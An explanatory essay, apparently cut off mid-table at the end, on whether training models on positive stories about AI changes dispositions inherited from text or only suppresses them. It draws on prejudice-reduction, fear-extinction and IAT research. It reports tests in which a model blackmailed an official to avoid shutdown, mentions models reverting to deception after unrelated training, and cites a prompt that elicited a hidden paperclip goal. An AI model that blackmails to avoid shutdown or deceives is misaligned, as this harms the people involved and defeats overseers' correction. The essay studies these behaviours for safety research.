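# Training away dispositions that models inherit from text about AI: lessons from prejudice-reduction research

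## What models inherit from text about AI, and how prejudice is studied

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting text that people have written. Some of that text is about artificial intelligence, and much of it is unflattering, including films in which a ship's computer kills the crew, novels about robot uprisings, and research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. A model may acquire dispositions from this text. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. An inherited disposition is one that a model picked up from its original training text without anyone intending it.

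Some researchers propose to counter the bad dispositions that models inherit from text about AI by training the models on new text in which AIs behave well. Psychologists have spent decades on a comparable project, trying to reduce prejudice by showing people examples that contradict common beliefs about a group. They have had great trouble telling whether people's attitudes changed or only their test results.

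### From web text to assistant

Developers build a model in stages. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a small research model and published the recipe. The model has 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network that determine its output. The first and largest stage was pretraining, in which the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Pretraining for this model used 500 billion tokens of general web text.

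Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It is not yet an assistant, but continuing text well already depends on keeping track of the people in it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) had a base model complete a short story in which Linda wants a job reference from David, who secretly wants the same job. In the model's ending, David writes a lukewarm reference. To produce that ending, the model has to represent what each of them wants and what Linda does not know. Marks and colleagues use the word "persona" for a character that a model can simulate, and they consider the assistant that people later talk to another persona.

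Midtraining came next and used another 50 billion tokens, drawn from longer and better documents with some multiple-choice questions mixed in. The task was still to predict the next token. Both stages together took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. To save computing time, a developer can go back to a finished pretraining run and repeat only the last tenth with different documents.

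Tice and colleagues then used post-training to turn the base model into an assistant. They first applied supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good replies in example conversations. They used 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety. They then applied preference training on 270,000 pairs, each containing two replies to the same request. This training raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one.

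Their model's training ended there, but commercial developers go on to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses this stage partly to teach harmlessness, by giving the model harmful requests and rewarding it for handling them well.

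Synthetic document finetuning usually takes place between pretraining and post-training. The developer decides what the model should learn, has another language model write thousands of articles, stories and papers in which that is true, and trains the base model to predict those documents as if they were ordinary web text. Anthropic's experiments then used a modest set of general chat transcripts to accustom the model to conversation without teaching it any particular behaviour.

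Training a model to predict descriptions of a character's behaviour can be enough to make the model behave that way when it plays the character. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and others trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German, although the training had contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

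### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that models become misaligned, meaning they act against what their developers and users intend, partly because their training text depicts misaligned AIs. For example, a model might learn to deceive from text about deceitful AIs. The proposed mechanism is that post-training teaches the model that the assistant is an AI, and the model fills in the rest of the assistant's character from the AIs described in its pretraining text.

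Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and started its private reasoning for it with words about taking care not to reveal a secret goal. The model completed the sentence with making paperclips, the stock example of a runaway AI's goal in writing about AI risk. They find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training had encouraged that goal. Because the prompt presupposed a secret goal, the case is evidence about where a model finds material for an AI character, but it is little evidence of what Claude pursues when nobody has started its reasoning for it.

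The idea that a language model simulates characters is older than the hypothesis that models inherit dispositions from text about AI. *Simulators* (janus, 2022) distinguished the model from the characters in its output, since the same model can produce agents with opposite goals depending on the text so far. In March 2025 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, posted *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). Turner argued that training a powerful model to predict essays about how powerful models will probably have bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals, and called for experiments to measure the effect and compare remedies. Three months later, *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) discussed the history of the assistant character. It describes a character whose creators left it badly underspecified, and treats AI safety researchers'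 published warnings and adversarial tests as part of the material that fills the gap.

Readers immediately objected to nostalgebraist's essay, and some of their objections apply to the remedy as much as to the diagnosis. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic offered a toy model with just two personas, one good and one bad. More discussion of misaligned AI in the pretraining text might shift the balance between them by a couple of bits, multiplying the odds of the bad one by about four. Hubinger argued that post-training applies pressure many orders of magnitude greater, so whichever persona it favours will win. If he is right, post-training should override the effect of a few million cheerful stories as easily as that of the gloomy ones. Vivek Hebbar replied that training does not work like a simple updating of odds, that the argument at best halves the worry, and that someone should measure how well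 early biases persist through later training.

Bronson Schoen raised a different doubt in a comment on Turner's post. Text about well-behaved AIs may not change a disposition like self-preservation, because a model can learn about self-preservation from almost any human story. Turner had cited an analysis using influence functions, a method for estimating which training documents contributed most to a given output. For an output in which an AI preferred to stay switched on, the top document was a script featuring HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Schoen pointed to the second-ranked document, a passage about a man dying of thirst who watches a snake approach, which doesn't mention AI.

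Others doubt that the effect is large enough to matter. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls anything it might write "a drop in the ocean" of training text. Turner has also been cautious, describing the hypothesis as still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

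Anthropic has since blamed pretraining for a failure in its own models. In tests of its 2025 model family, Claude 4, the model handled email inside a fictional organisation and found out that an official was having an affair and was about to shut it down. It sometimes resorted to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such conduct, but they now put most of the blame on the safety training's narrow coverage, which was almost entirely chat. They think that in an unfamiliar setting, with tools to use and a plot under way, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This is good evidence that the safety training was tied to one character. It doesn't show whether the underlying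 behaviour came from stories about AIs or, as with the man and the snake, from stories about anyone in danger.

One obvious response to bad text is to remove it. A commenter objected to Turner that a model could not stay ignorant of deception forever. Turner replied that a model may well know what deception is, and that what matters is whether training on claims that AIs deceive makes it more inclined to deceive.

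The other is to add better text. Marks and colleagues recommend generating stories and descriptions of AIs that behave admirably, then adding them to the pretraining data or using them in a separate midtraining phase. They compare such characters to a child's role models. They also want characters that are rare in existing fiction, such as an AI that is comfortable with being switched off, or one that can cooperate with many copies of itself. In a mid-2025 comment on nostalgebraist's essay, Marks had been less enthusiastic about the general idea, writing that it might help a bit but that post-training would still provide most of the assurance. In early results, Tice and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues both report less misbehaviour in tests after this kind of training.

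### Attitudes and how psychologists measure them

Social psychologists distinguish between stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination. A stereotype is a belief about what members of a group are like, prejudice is a negative attitude towards them, and discrimination is unequal treatment. Most adults can recite their society's common stereotypes, including adults who reject them. Similarly, a model can describe a scheming AI without being inclined to scheme.

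An explicit attitude is one that a person reports when asked. Respondents typically rate how warmly they feel towards a group on a scale from 0 to 100. This method is inexpensive and direct, but people may adjust their answers to look fair-minded, and they may not know their own reactions well. With implicit measures, researchers instead infer an attitude from how fast or how accurately someone performs a task that the attitude could make easier or harder. Psychologists call this an implicit attitude, though they disagree about whether it is separate from the explicit attitude or the same attitude measured differently.

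A counter-stereotype is an example that contradicts what people generally believe about a group. Interventions that use counter-stereotypes are simple to run. The experimenter randomly assigns volunteers to two groups. One group reads short biographies of widely admired Black people, for example, while the other reads about something unrelated, like flowers. Both groups then take the same test. Because the assignment was random, a difference in average scores larger than chance would produce is an effect of the reading. Training a model on positive text about AI has much the same design, with a model in place of the volunteers and far more text.

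The test is very often the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced in 1998. The respondent sits at a keyboard and sorts faces and words, one at a time and as fast as possible, with a left-hand and a right-hand key. A common version about race has seven blocks:

| Block | Left key | Right key | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White faces | Black faces | 20 |
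| 2 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words | 20 |
| 3 | White faces and pleasant words | Black faces and unpleasant words | 20 |
| 4 | Same as block 3 | Same as block 3 | 40 |
| 5 | Black faces | White faces | 20 |
| 6 | Black faces and pleasant words | White faces and unpleasant words | 20 |
| 7 | Same as block 6 | Same as block 6 | 40 |

Respondents learn the keys in blocks 1, 2 and 5, and the measurement comes from the combined blocks. Someone who associates pleasant things more readily with white people than with Black people should find blocks 3 and 4 easy, because the items they associate share a key, and should slow down in blocks 6 and 7. Half the respondents do the two pairings in the opposite order, because people tend to respond faster to whichever pairing comes first.

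Greenwald, Brian Nosek and Mahzarin Banaji published the usual scoring method in 2003. It discards responses over ten seconds and excludes anyone who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, which is too fast to have looked. After a mistake, the timer runs until the respondent presses the correct key, so errors count as slow responses. The score, called D, is the difference between the average response times under the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation of all the response times from both pairings.

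For example, suppose a person completes four trials in each block. Their times in block 3 are 600, 700, 750 and 850 milliseconds, an average of 725. Their times in block 6 are 650, 750, 800 and 900, an average of 775. The difference is 50 milliseconds, and the standard deviation of all eight times is 100, so D = 50 / 100 = 0.5. The scorer does the same for blocks 4 and 7. If that gives 0.3, the person's final score is the average of the two, 0.4.

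Dividing by the standard deviation matters because slower people show bigger gaps. A respondent who took twice as long on every trial would have a difference of 100 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 200, which gives the same D of 0.5. A score of zero means equal speed under both pairings, and scores can run from −2 to +2. Project Implicit, the organisation that offers the test to the public online, has described scores from 0.35 up to 0.65 as a moderate preference. Researchers have long disputed how steady a person's score is from week to week and how well it predicts conduct.

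To compare studies that use different scales, researchers report a standardised effect size, usually Cohen's d. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores within the groups. For example, if the averages are 0.40 and 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.40, d is 0.25.

If the volunteers who read the biographies score lower on the IAT than those who read about flowers, the reading may have weakened an association that took years to form. Or it may only have brought a few admired people to mind for a quarter of an hour, leaving the association unchanged. A single test straight after the reading cannot distinguish between these explanations. Similarly, a developer who trains a model on stories about honest AIs, and then finds that it no longer resorts to blackmail in a test, cannot tell from that result alone whether the disposition changed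 or only its expression.

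## The difference between suppressing a disposition and changing it

A glass in a padded box will not break if someone knocks the box, but it is still fragile. Glassblowers can make a new joint less fragile by cooling it slowly (annealing). Either measure may save the glass from a knock, so someone who sees only that the glass survived cannot tell which one protected it.

Suppressing a disposition stops it from showing in some conditions but leaves it in place. A durable change alters the disposition itself, so the effect persists over time or through further training, and across contexts and measures.

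### Masked dispositions

Many philosophers used to think that a statement about a disposition only described what would happen in certain conditions. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) calls this the simple conditional analysis. On this analysis, a thing is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if it underwent s. A glass is fragile, for example, if and only if it would break if struck.

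The packed glass is a counterexample to the analysis. It would not break if struck, so the analysis implies that it isn't fragile, but the packing hasn't changed the glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) traces this example to Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird. Philosophers now call the packing a mask and the glass's fragility a masked disposition.

The analysis fails in other ways too. C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device that makes the wire dead as soon as a conductor touches it. The wire is live, but it would not conduct if touched. Martin called a disposition "finkish" if it disappears when something triggers it. Lewis described the opposite error. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would come to pieces if struck near a person who hates the sound of styrofoam and tears up any dish that makes it. This person is a mimic, because they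 make the dish seem fragile.

A filter that blocks a language model's harmful replies masks the model's disposition to produce them. A prompt that supplies the bad behaviour itself may mimic a disposition the model doesn't have, as in Marks and colleagues' paperclip example.

Lewis repaired the analysis by adding a causal basis, an internal property of the object that helps cause the response when the disposition shows. A thing is disposed to give r in response to s if it has some internal property B such that, if s occurred and the thing kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause r. This handles Martin's wire, which has the right internal property and would lose it only on contact. It doesn't handle the packed glass, which keeps its structure when struck and still doesn't break. Lewis responded by describing the conditions more fully, so that the glass is disposed to break when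 struck without packing. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis in much the same way.

A causal basis and a full description of the conditions can make the distinction exact. Suppose a person or model is disposed to give response r in conditions c because of some internal basis B. An intervention suppresses the disposition if it leaves B unchanged but adds something that prevents r in some of those conditions. It changes the disposition if it alters B so that r would no longer follow in c even if nothing prevented it.

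Lewis also assumed that exact duplicates have the same dispositions. His example was a fragile glass whose owner, a sorcerer, will cast a protective spell the moment anything strikes it. The glass is identical to unprotected ones from the same production line, so it must be as fragile as they are. This argument applies literally to models, because a developer can copy them exactly. If one copy runs behind a filter and another runs without it, both have the same dispositions, though only the unfiltered copy shows them.

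Dispositions also come in degrees. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the possible cases. This account suits language models, which may answer the same prompt differently each time. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is very hard to say how to count or weight the possible cases. A developer who finds misbehaviour in 2% of test prompts has the same difficulty, because the percentage depends on which prompts they chose.

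### Fear that comes back

The basis of an attitude or of a model's behaviour is hard to find, so most of the evidence has to come from what the person or model does. Psychologists who study learning in animals have worked on this problem for a century.

In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone and then receives a shock. After several pairings, the tone alone frightens it. The experimenter then plays the tone many times without the shock until the rat stops showing fear, a procedure called extinction. The rat may have unlearned the fear, or it may have learned something else that suppresses it.

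An influential theory, the Rescorla-Wagner model, implies unlearning. In its simplest form, the strength V of the association between tone and shock changes on each trial by a fixed fraction of the rat's error:

new V = V + a(λ − V)

Here λ is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it doesn't, and a is the speed of learning. If a is 0.2 and V has reached 1, the first tone without a shock lowers V to 0.8 and the second to 0.64. After twenty such tones V is about 0.01, and the rat should be almost indistinguishable from one that never learned the fear. *The computational nature of memory modification* notes that researchers now widely reject this prediction.

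*Experimental Renewal in Human Participants*, by Nelson, Sanjuan and colleagues, describes an experiment that Mark Bouton and King published in 1983. All the rats learned to fear a tone in one chamber, Context A. Some then went through extinction in Context A, some in a different but equally familiar chamber, Context B, and some had no extinction at all. Fear faded at the same rate in both chambers. Every rat then heard the tone in Context A. Rats that had gone through extinction there showed very little fear, but on the first trial, those that had gone through it in Context B were as afraid as those that had never had extinction. The return of an extinguished response after a change of context is called renewal.

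Bouton and King also tested whether the rats had learned only that Context B was safe, and nothing new about the tone. They had taught the rats to fear a light as well, and they later extinguished that fear in Context B. If the rats had learned that the chamber was safe, fear of the light should have faded faster in those that had already been through extinction with the tone there, but it didn't.

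Nelson and colleagues found renewal in people. In their first experiment, 47 volunteers played a video game in which they clicked a mouse to fire torpedoes at a spaceship. A coloured sensor warned of an attack, and the players learned to hold their fire when it appeared. Fictional galaxies served as the contexts. After extinction in one galaxy, the habit returned when the players went back to the galaxy where they had learned it. In a second experiment, it also returned in a third, neutral galaxy, so leaving the galaxy where extinction took place was enough to bring it back.

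More extinction trials do not reliably prevent renewal. *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) reports an experiment in which rats had 84 extinction trials after only eight pairings of the signal with shock. They stopped showing fear by about the twentieth trial, but even after sixty or so more, the fear returned in the original context. Other researchers have found renewal after more than 160 trials.

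Extinguished fear can also return with time alone, an effect Pavlov discovered and called spontaneous recovery. In Bouton's laboratory, the response on the first trial after a delay was sometimes as strong as at the end of the original training. In reinstatement, the experimenter gives the animal a few shocks without the tone after extinction, and the animal fears the tone again when it next plays, often a day later. Animals may also relearn an extinguished response faster than they first learned it. Rabbits, for example, relearned to blink at a signal significantly faster than rabbits new to the signal learned to.

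Bouton concludes that extinction leaves the original lesson in place and adds a second. The tone then has two meanings, and context determines which one comes to mind, as it does when someone shouts "Fire!" in a cinema or at a shooting range. The second lesson seems to depend more on context than the first. The positive text about AI that developers add in midtraining also comes second, after the gloomier text of pretraining, but the order alone doesn't show that a network stores the two as a rat does.

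### Stereotypes that rebound

*Suppression as a Stereotype Control Strategy* (Monteith, Sherman and Devine, 1998) reviews three experiments on deliberate thought suppression that Neil Macrae and colleagues published in 1994. In the first, participants looked at a photograph of a skinhead and spent five minutes writing about a typical day in his life. The experimenters told some of them to avoid stereotypes. Everyone then wrote about a second skinhead, without that instruction. Those who had suppressed the stereotype wrote less stereotypical first passages than the others but more stereotypical second ones, an effect psychologists call a rebound.

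The second experiment replaced the second passage with a waiting room, where participants expected to meet the man in the photograph. His belongings were on a chair, and participants who had suppressed the stereotype sat further from it. In the third experiment, participants decided as quickly as they could whether strings of letters were words. Those who had suppressed the stereotype were faster to recognise words associated with skinheads.

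According to Daniel Wegner, suppressing a thought involves two processes. One takes effort and looks for something else to think about. The other automatically checks for the unwanted thought, which keeps that thought accessible. When the effort stops, the thought comes back more easily than if the person had never tried to avoid it.

Later evidence supports rebound in general better than it supports rebound of stereotypes. Macrae and colleagues found stereotype rebound again with male hairdressers, this time making people hold back through self-consciousness instead of an instruction. Earlier meta-analyses had found rebound in general, and *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) combined 31 studies and found it whether or not people had another demanding task while suppressing the thought. But the comparison groups in its studies deliberately concentrated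 on the thought, while Macrae's had no instruction about stereotypes, so the meta-analysis supports the skinhead result only indirectly.

Other findings on stereotypes are mixed. Kennedy (2009), in *Suppressing Stereotypes of the Poor*, reports that rebound can be positive as well as negative. Lenton, Bruder and Sedikides (2009), in *A Meta-Analysis on the Malleability of Automatic Gender Stereotypes*, found that interventions produced a small average reduction (standardised effect 0.32). That average combines suppression with very different methods, such as distraction, so it doesn't show whether suppression itself helped or backfired. Monteith and colleagues argue that rebound probably depends on people's initial level of prejudice and their goals, and that it would be premature to advise anyone to stop trying to suppress stereotypes. A rebound is therefore good evidence that someone was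 suppressing a stereotype, but the stereotype may remain even if no rebound occurs.

### Five tests

These findings suggest several ways to check whether an intervention changed a disposition or suppressed it, each somewhat different for people and models.

| Test | For a person | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Delay or further training | Measure the attitude again some weeks later | Train the model on unrelated material, then repeat the original test |
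| A new context | Test at work, if the intervention took place in a laboratory | Move from chat to a task with tools, or give the AI character another name |
| A different measure | After a questionnaire, observe where the person sits | After asking what it would do, put it in a simulation where it can do it |
| Speed of relearning | Present the old stereotype again and count the exposures before it returns | Train on examples of the old behaviour and count how many it takes |
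| A cost | See whether the person still acts fairly when it means giving something up | Set a task in which honest work earns a lower score than cheating |

Delayed testing needs the most adaptation to apply to models. People's memories shift over weeks, and the effects of many prejudice interventions fade, but a model's parameters stay the same until someone trains it again. Waiting a month before retesting a model therefore tests nothing. Further training is the closest equivalent to delay, because it disturbs what the model learned earlier.

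The renewal experiments can help in choosing contexts for the context test. An extinguished response returns most strongly where the animal first learned it. A model acquired its inherited dispositions from stories, forum arguments and research papers, so a scenario that resembles one of these is a harder test than another polite chat. Adding a reminder to the prompt, such as a short story about a deceitful AI, would be the counterpart of reinstatement.

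A different measure can detect what the original one missed, as the choice of waiting-room chair did in Macrae's second experiment. But two measures may also disagree because they reflect different dispositions. The disposition that shapes what a person writes with five minutes to think may not be the one that affects how fast they recognise a word.

*Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear* points out that an experimenter studying relearning can give exactly the same training before and after extinction and compare the effects. The other tests do not allow this comparison. It requires a learner that has never acquired the disposition. It is hard to find an adult who never learned a common stereotype, but a developer can, at some expense, train a second model from the start without the text that teaches the disposition.

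Fast relearning suggests that some of the old disposition survived. Slow relearning is harder to interpret. Bouton describes cases in which rats relearned a fear more slowly than they had first learned it, even though other evidence showed that the original learning was intact. The rats were still recalling what they had learned during extinction, and this interfered with relearning. An intervention could therefore pass a relearning test by strongly suppressing a disposition without changing it.

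Someone filling in a questionnaire loses nothing by rating every group warmly, and a model loses nothing by describing itself as honest. A person who is fair and a person who only wants to look fair will act the same way until fairness requires a sacrifice, so a test that requires one can help tell them apart. Failing this test doesn't prove suppression, however, because the new attitude may be real but weaker than the temptation.

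### Habits under control and models that revert

Suppose a woman grew up with a stereotype and has since rejected it. She still has the old reaction but always overrides it. She would do well on tests of prejudice given after a delay, in new settings, and even when acting without prejudice put her at a disadvantage. The test most likely to detect the old reaction is one that gives her no time to override it.

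In an experiment by Wegner and colleagues, which Monteith and colleagues also review, participants completed sentences such as "Women who go out with a lot of men are ...". Those told to avoid sexism gave fewer sexist completions than those told nothing when they had ten seconds to answer, but more when they had to answer immediately.

The woman's case is puzzling only if we treat "her prejudice" as one thing. She is not disposed to treat people unfairly when she has time to think, but the stereotype still tends to come to mind, and she may be disposed to act on it when rushed. Her effort masks that disposition, so by the definition above it is suppressed. Her considered judgement of the group may still have changed completely.

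A harder case is a model that behaves well under every prompt anyone has tried, then misbehaves in the old way after brief training on something unrelated. Some real models do this, passing the tests of context and measure but failing the test of further training. The relapse doesn't prove that the good behaviour was only a mask, because the later training altered the model's parameters. The model that misbehaves is no longer quite the model that passed. Similarly, a rubber ball that shatters when frozen was not necessarily fragile beforehand.

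When a model goes back to deceiving after later training, the amount and content of that training help show whether the disposition was still there. Thousands of examples of deception could teach almost any model to deceive. A few hundred examples of ordinary arithmetic contain nothing about deception, so if a model deceives after training on them, most of that tendency was probably there already. It would help to give the same arithmetic training to a control model that never had the disposition. If the control stays honest, the training uncovered something in the model that went back to deceiving, but if the control also starts to deceive, the training created the behaviour.

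### Suppression that never fails

Some philosophers would say that suppression no longer differs from change if it is built in and never fails, because a thing with such a safeguard lacks the disposition. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird (2007) return to Lewis's sorcerer, who now enchants the glass itself so that it loses its brittle structure whenever something strikes it. They argue that this glass is not fragile. They also compare two people who can drink milk. Joon is lactose intolerant and adds the enzyme lactase to the drink, while Jim's body makes lactase. Nobody would say that Jim is also intolerant and carries an antidote inside him.

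Ashwell, in *Superficial Dispositionalism* (2010), argues that anyone who accepts masks should also accept internal ones. Her example is a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin, which a person can swallow whole without harm. Removing the skin would not make the berry poisonous, because it already was. On this view, a perfectly suppressed disposition is still a disposition, so a model might have one that no prompt could bring out.

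Part of the disagreement is about which object has the disposition. In Handfield and Bird's example of a nuclear reactor, the uranium alone is disposed to melt down, but the uranium together with its control rods and a working fail-safe mechanism is not. Similarly, a chatbot service with a reliable filter may not be disposed to give dangerous instructions, even though the model inside it is.

That answer helps less when training has put the safeguard into the model's own parameters, because the model and the mask may not be clearly separable. But Handfield and Bird's argument concerns states that are both internal and relatively permanent. A safeguard that a little unrelated training can remove is hardly permanent, so even on their view the old disposition may still be there.

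While the model's parameters stay fixed, we would expect the same behaviour whether the disposition was suppressed or changed, so a user has no reason to prefer one explanation. The difference affects what a developer should expect when someone modifies the model. If the disposition was only suppressed, as in Ashwell's berry, a company that adapts the model to answer tax questions could bring back behaviour that appears nowhere in the company's own data.

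## Counter-stereotype interventions in people: immediate effects, replication and decay

In the 1990s, most psychologists expected implicit attitudes to resist change. John Bargh called the automatic stereotype a "cognitive monster" and wrote in 1999 that people could do little to control its influence once it had taken hold. Two years later, Nilanjana Dasgupta and Anthony Greenwald reported that a short quiz about famous people had greatly reduced students' scores on a race IAT. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with much larger groups, compared similar interventions with other methods, and tested people again days later.

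### A quiz about famous people

*(When) Do Counterattitudinal Exemplars Shift Implicit Racial Evaluations?* (Kurdi, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), which Dasgupta co-wrote, describes the quiz in detail. Students at the University of Washington thought they were taking a general knowledge test. On each trial they saw a photograph of a famous American with two descriptions and had to choose the correct one. The Black people were all widely admired, such as Martin Luther King, Colin Powell and Michael Jordan, while the white people were all notorious, such as Al Capone and the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer. The two descriptions were always equally flattering or unflattering. For Capone, the choice was between a gangster who terrorised Chicago and the leader of an anti-government militia, so even a wrong guess linked him with something bad.

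The students then sorted the names by race, which ensured they had noticed race. A control group did the same tasks with flowers and insects. Nobody told either group about the pattern in the pictures.

On the IAT that followed, the students who had seen the famous people showed much less preference for white people than the control group (d = 0.94). If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the first group scored lower than about 83% of the control group. Dasgupta and Greenwald tested the students again 24 hours later and still found a difference. The two groups did not differ in the racial attitudes they reported.

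This comparison involved only 33 people, 18 who saw the famous faces and 15 controls. The standard error of d is roughly the square root of 1/18 + 1/15 + d²/66, or about 0.37. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.2 to 1.7, which is consistent with anything from a small effect to a very large one.

Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With groups of 18 and 15 people, a difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold only if the observed d is above about 0.7. If the true effect were 0.2, most experiments of this size would find nothing significant, and any that did would overstate the effect more than threefold. If journals mainly publish significant results, readers will mainly see these exaggerated estimates.

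### Larger replications

Jennifer Joy-Gaba and Brian Nosek repeated the intervention with large samples in 2010. They found effects of 0.17 and 0.14, less than a fifth of the original, and called their paper *The Surprisingly Limited Malleability of Implicit Racial Evaluations*. The effect was about the same in person and online, and for students and adult volunteers.

Kurdi and colleagues tried again in the early 2020s. They first asked 244 people how they felt about the original famous faces, then changed three whose reputations had shifted. Morgan Freeman and Stevie Wonder replaced Bill Cosby and Tiger Woods, and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein replaced the radio host Howard Stern. Among 1,108 American volunteers, the average IAT score was 0.33 in the control group and 0.32 after the quiz, an effect of 0.02.

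The team had written new instructions for this experiment because they believed the originals were lost. They then found the originals and reran the experiment with 360 people, getting an effect of −0.04, slightly in the wrong direction. A third version used better photographs and the most strongly liked and disliked people from the survey. Its effect of 0.15 was not significant, but with only 334 people, the experiment could not rule out an effect as large as Joy-Gaba and Nosek's. The average effect across the three experiments, weighted by sample size, is about 0.03.

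Other versions of the task did lower scores. In one, the instructions said that the Black people would be admired and the white people disliked, and every description mentioned the person's race. This produced an effect of 0.18. In another, volunteers watched famous faces appear with labels such as "civil rights leader". The control group averaged 0.37 on the IAT. Volunteers told to learn which type of person went with which type of description averaged 0.26, and those also told the pattern in advance averaged 0.19.

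Telling people about a pattern could work better than showing it. In an experiment with ordinary faces instead of famous ones, some volunteers saw 36 pairings of Black faces with pleasant drawings and white faces with unpleasant ones. Others only read that they would see such pairings, and took the IAT before seeing any. Average IAT scores were 0.38 in the control group, 0.23 in the group that saw the pairings, and 0.12 in the group that only read about them.

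Kurdi and colleagues conclude that admired and disliked examples can shift implicit attitudes if people notice the pattern. Across all seven experiments, participants who could report the pattern afterwards showed about twice the shift of those who couldn't. In one experiment, even a group who heard the pattern in advance showed no significant shift, but only 42% of the participants in that experiment could report the pattern later, compared with 67% and 85% in the two successful experiments with famous faces.

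Noticing the pattern could lower a score by helping people learn a new association. It might also give them a rule, "Black goes with good", to apply a minute later in a test where they press one key for both. Kurdi and colleagues acknowledge that people may only have retrieved things they already knew about the groups. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so their results don't show how long the shifts last.

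It is still unclear why the original effect was so large. Kurdi and colleagues doubt that it was a false positive, because some of Joy-Gaba and Nosek's results were statistically significant. They think the effect may have shrunk as American society changed. In the late 1990s, seeing a series of Black people who were all admired may have surprised students more, and surprise helps people learn. Replication Index's *Why You Should Not Trust IAT Researchers* (2024) objects that the argument against a false positive relies on statistical significance and overlooks effect size, since the 2010 effects were already much closer to zero than to the 2001 result.

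The objection is a good one, because a small true effect, exaggerated by a small first experiment, would explain both the 2001 and the 2010 results without any change in society. It would not fully explain why the close replications in the 2020s found almost nothing, so the effect may have declined as well. Nobody asked the original students whether they had noticed the pattern, so the surprise explanation is very hard to test now.

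### A contest between seventeen interventions

By the early 2010s, psychologists had published many ways to lower IAT scores, but each team used its own participants, tests and comparison groups. *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (Lai, Marini and colleagues, 2014) reports a contest under common rules. Research teams submitted 17 interventions that people could complete online, most in five minutes or less. The organisers tested them on a total of 17,021 non-Black participants over four rounds, and teams could revise their entries between rounds.

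Eight of the 17 interventions worked. The most effective was a story in which the reader, walking home from a bar at night, is attacked by a white man and rescued by a young Black man. Participants were then told that the next task was supposed to confirm that white is bad and Black is good, and were asked to keep the story in mind during it. The effect size was 0.24 in the first round. The team then made the story longer and more violent, and the effect size in later rounds ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

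In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Calvin Lai counted the successful interventions by type. Four of the five that used counter-stereotypical examples worked, as did both that repeatedly paired faces with good or bad words. Only one of five appeals to egalitarian values worked, and none of the three interventions that asked people to take a Black person's perspective did. A video meant to inspire admiration for moral behaviour also failed.

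Some interventions failed even though many people would expect them to help. A game that rewarded players for recognising a Black person's emotions had an effect of −0.02 over two rounds, and imagining a pleasant conversation with a Black stranger had an effect of 0.01. In one round, participants who wrote a short essay in favour of treating all people equally afterwards showed a slightly stronger preference for white people than the control group. Other versions of that intervention had no effect.

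In another entry, participants imagined surviving a nuclear war and read about their friends in the camp, most of whom were Black and had useful skills. This had no significant effect. The team added white enemies for the next round, and the effect rose to 0.73, but it fell to 0.21 in the final round after the team changed the faces. The IAT measures preference for one group relative to another, so a lower score can be hard to interpret. It may mean that people think better of Black people or that they think worse of white people.

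None of the interventions consistently changed participants' self-reported attitudes. Some participants took a different implicit test that included Asian and Hispanic people, and the benefits extended only weakly to those groups, so the interventions apparently did little to weaken any general tendency to favour white people.

Dropout was the contest's one serious weakness. Between a quarter and a third of the people who started each round quit before the end, and the rate differed between interventions. If a gruesome story drove away the people with the strongest preferences, the average score of those who remained would fall even if nobody's attitude had changed. A later study helps to rule this out, because almost everyone finished the first session and the real interventions had nearly the same effects as in the contest.

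### Testing again after a few days

That later study, *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (Lai, Skinner and colleagues, 2016), tested the contest's eight successful interventions and a sham, which was an exercise in faking the IAT. The 6,321 participants in its two experiments were all students, and again none were Black. They took an IAT right after the intervention and another in a second session, on average about three days later in the first experiment and two days later in the second. In the larger experiment, 92% of the students came back.

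The table gives effect sizes relative to a control group that had no intervention. Positive numbers mean less preference for white people.

| Intervention | 2014 contest, at once | 2016, at once | 2016, after a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story of an attack and a rescue | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
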